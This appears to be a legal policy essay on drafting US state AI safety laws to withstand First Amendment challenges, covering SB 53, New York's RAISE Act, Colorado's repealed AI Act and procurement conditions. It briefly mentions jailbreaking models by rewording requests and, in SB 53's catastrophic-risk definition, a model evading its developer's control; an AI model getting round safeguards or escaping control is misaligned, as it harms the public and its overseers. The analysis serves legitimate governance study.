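# What AI safety laws leave uncovered when they are drafted to survive free-speech challenges

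## Why does the First Amendment shape AI safety law?

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts hold the states to the same limit. AI safety laws, which aim to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, can conflict with this limit because the most widely used AI systems, large language models, produce words. If a state prohibits a model from generating instructions for culturing a pathogen, it also restricts what people may read, and a developer can ask a court to strike the law down for that reason.

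Lawmakers who fear such a lawsuit can avoid regulating speech and regulate the company instead: its contracts with government, the computing power it uses, its safety procedures, or what it knew. We call this speech-resilient design. But each way of drafting leaves a coverage gap, meaning a developer, model, act or moment that could contribute to a catastrophe and that the law does not cover.

The fear has some basis. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which placed general duties of care on those who develop and deploy AI systems. Within three weeks, as National Law Review recounts, the two sides had agreed to suspend enforcement, and on 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement without those duties. The state gave way before any court had ruled on the free-speech claim. The First Amendment was only one of several pressures, since xAI also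 raised due process, equal protection and the limits on state power over interstate commerce, and the governor had voiced reservations about the original law when signing it.

### How courts test a law that touches speech

A content-based rule applies because of what someone says. Critics see California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") as an AI example. Under the law, whose main requirements start on 1 July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must take reasonable measures against, among other things, "excessive praise or flattery" of a minor. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, opposes the law. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* argues that nobody can tell how much praise is excessive, and that the interference would be obvious if a state applied the same standard to books or ordinary conversation.

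Courts usually review content-based speech rules under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the state to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied this test and struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A statute that barred language models from discussing virology would face the same test. Few interests are more compelling than preventing a pandemic, but the ban would probably fail the tailoring requirement because it would also prevent vaccine researchers from using the models for their work.

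A content-neutral rule applies regardless of what anyone says. For example, a law might require every chatbot user to open an account. Courts review such rules under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) expects age checks on all chatbots to have a good chance of passing that test.

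The government can also violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, which means legally requiring someone to say or publish something. A statute that orders a developer to post its safety plan on its website does this. Courts are more lenient when the required disclosure is factual, uncontroversial and about the speaker's own goods or services. Lawyers call this the Zauderer standard, after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. A requirement to state a model's release date and the languages it supports fits the standard comfortably, but a requirement to publish an opinion on whether the model could help kill thousands of people fits it less well.

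A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, while an ordinary penalty punishes it afterwards. Thayer notes that the founding generation understood the right to free speech to include freedom from prior restraints, and modern courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. If publishing a model's trained parameters counts as speech, a law requiring official approval before each publication would be open to challenge as a prior restraint.

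All of these tests assume that the law affects speech. Conduct gets much less protection, even when the person acting means to send a message. In the leading case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* sets out the test the Court used. Government may regulate expressive conduct if it has the constitutional power to do so, if the rule furthers an important or substantial interest, if that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and if the rule restricts speech no more than the interest requires. O'Brien lost because the government had punished him for destroying the card, regardless of his message.

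For AI, the line between speech and conduct separates a chatbot that describes where to find vintage trainers from an agent that buys them with the user's payment details. FIRE warns against classifying whole systems this way, since one system can switch between speaking and acting within a single task. The distinction matters for safety law because an agent that breaks into a power company's network is acting, while a model that explains to a human attacker how to do it appears to be speaking.

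### Are a model's outputs speech?

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the app's characters, took his own life. The company moved to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, she declined because of the motion's procedural posture, and she let claims about defective design and failure to warn proceed by treating the app as a product for those claims.

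Corbin Barthold thinks she went badly wrong. He is a litigator who has since joined NetChoice, the technology trade association that brought one of the main Supreme Court cases on social media. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) first warns that if outputs are not speech, government may dictate both what a model must refuse to say and what it must say. His main argument rests on the reader's rights, not the machine's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for foreign propaganda addressed to them, and in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) it protected a man's right to possess obscene material at home. Barthold reads these cases as establishing a right to encounter ideas that the state considers dangerous. He argues that developers have a claim of their own, since they choose the training data, set the goals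 and build the filters, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. He also argues that calling the model a product does not help the state, because a book is a product too.

Thayer replies with three recent Supreme Court decisions. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. It reasoned that a state with the power to regulate something also has the ordinary means of doing so, online and offline, and Thayer thinks this reasoning applies beyond pornography. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the majority set aside the question of "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", and Thayer thinks a chatbot answering prompts is more like those feeds than like an editor. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Court let Congress force the sale of TikTok because a concern unrelated to content, data collection, was enough to justify the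 law.

These cases weaken the claim of full protection somewhat, but less than Thayer suggests. In *Paxton* and *TikTok* the Court still applied intermediate scrutiny (in *TikTok* it assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied), and neither case concerned a rule about what an AI system may say. The passage in *Moody* leaves a question open, and the opinion otherwise treats a platform's choices about its feed as expressive. Barthold's precedents are also limited, because they protect people who want to read what another person wrote. The Supreme Court has never said whether the reader's right extends to text that no person wrote.

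Much of the dispute is over whether protection requires a speaker with something to say or only a willing listener. The state has much more room to regulate outputs if a speaker is required. The plaintiff in *Garcia* argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a human being's intent to communicate, and relied on an appeals court's refusal to recognise free-speech rights in a talking cat called Blackie, a precedent described in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. At a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held on 22 September, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that some of the choices developers make in building a chatbot are expressive, and that it is a mistake to say that everything is speech or that nothing is.

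No appellate court has settled whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment* reports that Character Technologies sought immediate review in *Garcia*, but the case settled in January 2026 with the question still open, and a search for later appellate rulings found none. Trial courts have differed. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested outputs could be expressive. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that a woman whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University has asked a federal court to reject a First Amendment defence by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Two narrower questions appear just as unsettled: how far a developer's training choices are its own expression,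 and when an AI agent's acts stop being speech.

A legislator drafting a bill this year therefore has to guess whether courts will treat AI outputs as protected speech. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that they are not, which would leave room for direct rules on dangerous outputs. But if a legislator relies on that view and it loses, a court could strike down the whole statute. Even Thayer, despite his doubts about AI speech, advises lawmakers to avoid content-based restrictions, so a cautious bill looks much the same whichever side is right.

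### Four ways to draft around the problem

Cautious lawmakers have four main strategies, which they can combine. The case for each is inferred from older law about booksellers, protesters and social networks, so "safer" here means more likely to survive a free-speech challenge, not certain to.

- Procurement conditions put safety terms into government contracts. They look safer because the state is then acting as a customer choosing what to buy, and a developer that dislikes the terms can turn the contract down.
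- Compute thresholds apply a law only to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. That number is the same whether the model writes sonnets or malware, so the trigger looks content-neutral.
- Process and security duties oblige a developer to test its models, guard them against theft and report accidents. Most of this is conduct, which the state can regulate without touching what a model says (the duties to publish are the exception).
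- Knowledge requirements make a developer liable only if it knew of the danger. They borrow from *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a city punish a bookseller for an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it, since sellers facing that risk would clear their shelves of lawful books too.

Texas's AI statute, in force since 1 January 2026, requires intent, a stricter standard than knowledge. It forbids people to develop or deploy AI systems with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging crime. National Law Review notes that liability depends on the developer's intent, regardless of how others later misuse the system.

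Four state laws matter most for catastrophic harm, and they rely mainly on the second and third strategies:

- California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, makes developers of the largest models publish safety information and report serious incidents.
- California's SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-recognised auditors; Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, and the California State Senate gives 1 January as its effective date.
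- New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and received its final form on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records; it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, is the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the start of the audit duty a year later, on 1 January 2028.

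### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk by scale and by mechanism. On scale, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) will materially contribute to one of two results: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident. On mechanism, the model must in that incident be doing at least one of the following:

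- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, a catastrophic risk must meet the scale test and involve at least one of the three mechanisms, though Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists all four as alternatives. A model that might escape its developer's control therefore poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably contribute to harm on that scale. Deaths from separate incidents are not added together, so fifty incidents with one death each would not meet the test.

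The statute also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, along with harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. A third exclusion covers information in a model's output that the public could already get, in substantially similar form, from a library book or another source that is not a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data).

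SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both speech and conduct, since help with a weapon often consists of words, while an autonomous cyberattack is an act. The law avoids most First Amendment problems by banning neither. Instead, it requires large developers to adopt, follow and publish a framework for managing these risks.

### Four questions for finding a gap

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates, so two companies with equally capable models can have quite different duties to the public. A procurement condition instead applies to companies that want government contracts.

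The California and New York laws both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which leaves out models trained with fewer. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may require further legislation.

A process duty requires a developer to follow a procedure, such as writing a safety framework or reporting an incident. An outcome standard sets how safe the result must be, for instance by forbidding the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer can follow every step of a procedure and still release something dangerous. If liability depends on what the developer knew, a company that never looked for risks may be in a better position than one that did.

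AI safety laws differ in whether they apply before or after harm occurs. A requirement to assess a model before release can, at best, prevent a disaster. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and by then the model has usually done something already. Lawsuits come even later, and although the prospect of one may make a developer more careful, a company facing claims from a mass-casualty event could run out of money long before it had paid them.

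## What have lawmakers given up, and was free speech the reason?

The four state laws require less of developers than their critics wanted, and less than legislators in California and New York first voted for. This section examines whether the First Amendment explains the difference, starting with the strongest rules anyone has seriously proposed and how each would fare in court.

### Rules on dangerous outputs

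The most direct approach is to regulate what a model produces. Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no set of safety laws can work without this, and he calls the other strategies "second-best, at best". He teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

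His argument starts from the fact that a language model's behavior comes from training, not from rules that engineers write. Training produces billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read them well enough to predict how the model will behave. A legislature therefore cannot write a rule that requires safe code, or list the training data that would guarantee a safe model. It can instead let developers train a model, have someone test its outputs, and attach legal consequences to the results. If the model regularly gave highly dangerous answers, the law could forbid its release or even require the developer to destroy it. For milder and rarer failures, the developer might owe a penalty for each bad output.

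Salib also proposes a buffer zone of outputs that would trigger a legal response even though they are not catastrophic in themselves. He wants it because users can jailbreak a model by wording their requests to get around its safety training. Suppose a model refuses in testing to explain how to make the nerve agent VX, but explains how to make tear gas and rat poison. Once millions of people are trying to jailbreak it, it may well explain VX too. He wants much of the legal response to come before release, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic afterwards.

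The First Amendment problem is worst when a law builds in a margin of error. If outputs are protected speech, Salib thinks a ban limited to the deadliest ones might survive strict scrutiny, but a ban with that margin might fail the tailoring requirement. The test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which covers speech that incites lawless action, could be even harder for the state to meet because it requires intent and imminent harm. Models misbehave without anyone intending it, and the point of testing is to act long before harm is imminent.

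Salib's solution is to deny that model outputs are protected speech. He reasons that developers have never thought about most of what their models will produce and would disagree with much of it, while users ask questions because they don't have the answers. He sees a developer's relationship to a model's words as roughly like a parent's relationship to a child's. The public would keep some protection as readers of outputs and as writers who use models as tools, but laws affecting those interests face more lenient tests, and he expects rules on deadly outputs to pass them.

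Salib argues convincingly that someone has to test outputs, but a state could use the test results as evidence and regulate the model's release rather than regulate outputs directly. That would help most with models that do dangerous things, such as breaking into networks during a test. It would help less when the danger is in what a model says, because a court could see a ban on releasing models that explain how to make viruses as an indirect content-based rule.

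### Licensing models and classifying research

Two other proposals go further than any state has. Mark and Scher (2025) assess the legal risks of each in *Governing AI R&D*. Alex Mark was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. On its page for the project, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), MIRI describes the work as a starting point in a field outside its team's expertise, so it is best read as an overview of the arguments.

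Under licensing, which Mark and Scher call approval regulation, a developer would have to show the government that a model is safe before going ahead. They consider requiring approval before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights (the trained parameters), or sells online access to it. The precedents are aircraft certification, drug trials and nuclear plant permits. The scheme would cover universities as well as companies and would amount to an outcome standard.

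Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold licensing. They expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They rely on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case in which an academic challenged export controls on his encryption program. They do not expect it to protect weights, because weights instruct a machine and people don't use them to communicate with each other. If a court disagreed about weights, licensing would become an administrative prior restraint. Courts accept such permit systems if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, judges can review them and the government has to justify a refusal.

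The tests themselves could still face strict scrutiny, because checking whether a model will explain how to build a bioweapon means looking at content. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They think that reasoning fits bioweapons well, but warn that some courts may find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

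This is probably too optimistic. Mark and Scher acknowledge that *Bernstein* binds no other court. *Holder* concerned help to named terrorist organisations, whereas refusing a licence would keep a model from everyone, so narrow tailoring would be harder to show. Mark and Scher are more cautious in their advice to policymakers, which is to assume that courts will give AI a high level of protection.

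They see administrative law as the larger obstacle to licensing. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), federal agencies have needed clear authorisation from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance, and no agency has that authority over AI capabilities. Even a new agency would be slow. A significant federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, then 30 to 180 days open for public comment, then up to 90 more in a final review. Those steps can take seven months to a year, not counting drafting. Congress could waive most of them. They don't bind state legislatures, which have their own procedures, so the First Amendment would be a bigger share of the problem for a state that wanted to license models than it is for the federal government.

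Research classification would give officials power to keep dangerous AI findings secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons research. It could cover a new training method before anyone had used it to build a model, but it is also far more vulnerable in court. Stopping a researcher from publishing is a classic prior restraint, and since the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher find one case in which a court directly addressed research that is secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information. The government in that case could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs,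 but Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, thought the dangers of AI had not been comparably demonstrated.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from specified kinds of attack. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train such a model. SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, contains none of these duties.

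The narrowing began before the veto, in August 2024, when Wiener accepted amendments that removed a planned state regulator for frontier models and restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. He said he was responding to concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry. Lobbying caused these losses, and the provisions had very little to do with speech.

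Newsom vetoed the rest on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and that it might curtail innovation. None of these objections concerns free speech. OpenAI had argued that such rules should come from the federal government, but Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it rested on evidence. He didn't discuss the bill's duties one by one, so he gave no separate reason for rejecting the shutdown duty or the audits.

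Newsom's stated reasons also conflict with what he later signed. SB 53 still selects models by training compute and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, so on the point that troubled him most, it is narrower than the bill he rejected. Industry pressure explains the result better. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. When Newsom signed it, he praised its balance between protecting the public and letting the industry thrive.

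California dropped a duty to be able to switch a model off and a duty on data-centre operators to know their customers, neither of which restricts anyone's speech. It kept a duty to publish a safety framework, which does compel speech. A legislature worried mainly about the First Amendment would have kept the first two duties and hesitated over the third.

### The release ban in New York's RAISE Act

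The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. The limit is $1 million rather than $10 million for a developer's first violation, and $3 million rather than $30 million after that.

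Hochul's public explanation was that the law built on California's framework and gave two leading technology states a common benchmark. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to litigate against state AI laws, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. A law that matched California's would have left New York less isolated as a target, though whether this influenced Hochul is a guess.

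The ban didn't require official approval before release, so it was further from a prior restraint than licensing is, and it named no topics. But a developer could still have challenged it on free-speech grounds, arguing that releasing a model is publishing, that the risk in question came from what the model might tell people, and that "unreasonable risk" was too vague a standard for something so close to speech. These arguments are respectable, and they apply equally to the ban in SB 1047. Legislators could reasonably have dropped the release bans out of constitutional caution, but neither governor gave that as the reason.

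### A speech claim against Colorado's duty of care

xAI's suit over the Colorado AI Act did set a free-speech claim against a duty of care. The act, SB 24-205, required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. Catastrophic risk was not its subject. But a legislature might use the same legal tool, a general duty to take reasonable care, against cyberattacks or bioweapons.

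xAI filed *xAI v. Weiser*, named after Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. Its First Amendment claim had three strands, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The company argued that the law would force it to alter the training and outputs of its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's views on contested subjects, that it compelled disclosures about how developers reduce bias, and that it burdened users' right to receive information. For support it cited *Moody* and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, which Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) calls the first federal attempt to invalidate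 a state AI law. The department's own complaint rested on equal protection, so the federal government was not suing over speech.

The two sides then agreed to a pause that kept the court from ruling on the speech claim. Weiser would not enforce the law until 14 days after a decision on a preliminary injunction. *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports that xAI agreed in return to request that injunction within 28 days after the state finished its rules for the law or any replacement. The court approved the agreement on 27 April. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Tech Times reports that both chambers passed it within eight days, by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1.

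Colorado's new law governs automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes its requirements as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The law no longer includes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms, or the annual impact assessments.

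Read from April onwards, this looks like a state folding under a lawsuit. The longer history points elsewhere:

- The reservations that Governor Jared Polis stated on signing the original law, in May 2024, were about innovation and competition.
- In 2025 five other leading Colorado Democrats successfully pressed the legislature to delay it, as KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) recounts. Weiser, the official xAI would later sue, was one of them.
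- In August 2025 Weiser called the bill "really problematic" and said it needed fixing, a remark that xAI (2026) quoted against him in its complaint.
- On 17 March 2026, about three weeks before the suit, the governor's working group published a proposal to rewrite the law.

Accounts of the change repeatedly mention cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the replacement as the result of several years of negotiation between supporters of regulation and groups worried about costs and burdens on companies. MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026) summarises an announcement in which Polis's office spoke of keeping Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that Polis had also supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. He therefore had reason to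 oppose the old act even without a lawsuit.

One record links the suit to the repeal, but it doesn't show that the suit caused the repeal. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser, in their joint motion to pause the case, cited the possibility that legislators would replace the law. The coming repeal was therefore a reason to pause the suit. Tech Times does list the suit among the causes of the repeal, and Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, attributes the repeal to "industry pressure and legal challenges".

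EPIC, a privacy group, observes that the replacement removes many of the provisions xAI attacked and may make some or all of its claims moot. Legislators drafting around the complaint would have made these cuts, but so would legislators who simply wanted to remove the most expensive duties, since those were the ones xAI attacked. The new law's disclosure duties slightly favour the cost explanation, because xAI had objected to compelled disclosure as well. However, the new duties may be safer under *Zauderer*, since telling a consumer that a machine helped to reject their loan is more plainly factual than describing one's efforts against bias. The new law did not give the state much certainty. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge it too, and Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, a case summary dated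 1 June, still lists the suit as ongoing.

The suit most plausibly sped up a change Colorado was already making. Legislators had other reasons to hurry, since the session was due to end on 13 May and the old law was due to take effect on 30 June. The First Amendment would deserve more of the credit for the change if legislators said in committee hearings or floor debates that they were dropping the duty of care to escape the speech claim, and almost none if the March proposal had already left that duty out.

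### Sorting the losses by cause

| What was dropped | Reason or pressure on record | Exposed on speech grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties before harm occurs (SB 1047, narrowed in August 2024) | Industry objections, which Wiener acknowledged | Barely |
| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk (SB 1047) | Veto of the whole bill over its selection of models by size, its disregard of how they are used, and the cost to innovation | Yes, to a moderate degree |
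| Shutdown capability and customer checks (SB 1047) | Same veto, no separate reason | Barely |
| Yearly outside audits (SB 1047) | Same veto, no separate reason | Only where results must be published |
| Ban on deploying models that pose unreasonable risk (RAISE) | Consistency with California; federal pressure in the background | Yes, to a moderate degree |
| Duty of care against discrimination (Colorado) | Cost and innovation, after years of complaints; federal intervention and xAI's suit near the end | Yes, and xAI sued on this ground |

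Some people in the California debate doubted that a state should regulate frontier AI at all, but Newsom rejected that view. A speech objection is not the main reason on record in any row of the table. Colorado comes closest, but the speech objection there came late and alongside several others.

However, these records miss bills that a legislative lawyer talked a senator out of introducing, because governors write veto messages only about bills that reach their desks. If the First Amendment has weakened AI safety law, much of its effect may be on bills that were never introduced. None of the four state laws contains anything like Salib's buffer zone of prohibited outputs, a licence to train or a power to classify research. Advice like Mark and Scher's, to assume strong First Amendment protection, keeps such ideas out of bills.

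Even for licensing, free speech isn't the only possible explanation, because developers would fight a licensing scheme on cost alone. Congress offers a partial comparison, since it faces the same First Amendment as the states but has clear power over interstate commerce. Benesch reported in July 2026 that House members were considering a bipartisan framework for large frontier developers. It listed the framework's contents as risk-management plans, incident reports, audits and strict penalties, with no mention of licensing.

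## How many frontier developers can government purchasing conditions reach?

A government buying AI can put requirements in a contract that might not survive a court challenge if they were in a statute. For example, a state buying a chatbot for its public hospitals can require the supplier to test whether the model will help with bioweapons, train it to refuse such requests, and report any failure within a day. The duty to refuse would be a content-based rule in a general law, but in a contract it only describes the product the state wants.

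The agency puts its terms in the call for bids, and the winning bidder accepts them by signing. If the supplier breaks a term, the agency can demand a correction, withhold payment or end the contract. A supplier that knowingly lies about its compliance risks triple damages under the federal False Claims Act. The government can also debar a company for serious misconduct, which shuts it out of new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. These remedies don't let the agency take a dangerous model away from the supplier's other customers.

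The federal government already sets terms as a buyer that it could not impose as a regulator. In July 2025 President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to charge suppliers for removing models that don't comply. A law imposing ideological neutrality on every chatbot in the country would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Neither rule is aimed at catastrophic risk, and Hegseth's prevents suppliers from setting contractual limits stricter than the law.

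### Where the buyer's freedom ends

The main limit comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck the condition down, holding that Congress may define the programme it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

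Under this rule, the state can decide what its hospital chatbot refuses to answer. It probably cannot make the developer build the same refusals into the version sold to the public, if courts treat that version's outputs as the developer's speech. The state also cannot require the developer to declare publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

The case leaves more room for conditions on conduct. A clause requiring a contractor to protect all its model weights from theft, including those of models it never sells to the government, would regulate security rather than speech. Conditions that cover a whole company have a precedent. From 1965 until Trump revoked it in 2025, an executive order required most large federal contractors to avoid discrimination throughout their businesses, not just on government work. But a president who acts without Congress needs authority from the procurement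 statutes, and several appeals courts refused to let the 2021 vaccine mandate for contractors take effect because they doubted that those statutes authorized it.

Contractors also keep some freedom to criticise the government. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court extended to contractors a test developed for public employees, which weighs their speech on public matters against the government's interest in getting its work done. The test gives the government more leeway than it has as a regulator, but only when it acts as a customer, for instance by ending a contract.

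### Counting the contractors

The Pentagon made its largest known direct awards to frontier developers in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) lists four, worth up to $200 million each, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed to use models from eight companies, including Google and xAI, on classified systems. No national register covers state contracts, so the table shows federal business only.

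| Developer | Federal business | Main products involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pentagon award of up to $200 million | ChatGPT, Codex |
| Google | Pentagon award of up to $200 million; classified use | Gemini |
| xAI | Pentagon award of up to $200 million; classified use | Grok |
| Anthropic | Pentagon award of up to $200 million, since cancelled; civilian agencies may still buy | Claude Gov |
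| Meta | No large award found; agencies may use its free models | Llama |
| Mistral (France) | None found | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese laboratories | None found; several agencies ban DeepSeek from their devices | None |

The bottom three rows are less certain than the top four. The Congressional Research Service was writing about Anthropic rather than surveying developers, and it doesn't name the six other companies, so Meta could be among them. In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, cleared agencies to use Meta's Llama. Since anyone can download Llama free of charge, the government had little to buy and therefore little to attach conditions to. A purchasing rule can keep Chinese developers' models off government computers, but it gives those developers no reason to build the models differently.

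The awards are small next to the developers' other income. Anthropic's was worth at most $100 million a year over two years. That was about 0.7% of the company's run-rate revenue (a yearly estimate based on current sales) in February 2026, which was $14 billion, and about 0.3% by early April, when run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, so even the full $200 million in a single year would be less than 0.1% of its revenue. An award this size matters most to xAI, which has the smallest sales of the four. Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, a major NASA and Pentagon contractor, so he has more to lose from a quarrel with the government than xAI's own contracts.

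Civilian agencies have even less money to withhold. Under agreements that GSA announced in August and September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 for an agency's access, Google 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. Developers charging so little presumably want something other than the fee, such as prestige or a foothold with a customer that may spend more later. That gives the government some influence, but the contracts don't show how much.

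Counting direct awards also misses sales through other companies. The Congressional Research Service found a single contract with Anthropic on the government's public spending website, a State Department award of $18,960. But the Pentagon had been using Claude through partner companies' platforms, and defence contractors had built it into their own products. Anthropic told the court that the full set of federal restrictions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Those estimates are for a ban far wider than any ordinary contract condition.

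### What a contract misses at a company that signs it

A developer can meet every term of a government contract with one product and sell a quite different one to millions of other people. Anthropic, for example, makes a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, for national security users. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and its usage policy permits work that the commercial policy forbids, including offensive cyber operations. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange access better suited to public health work.

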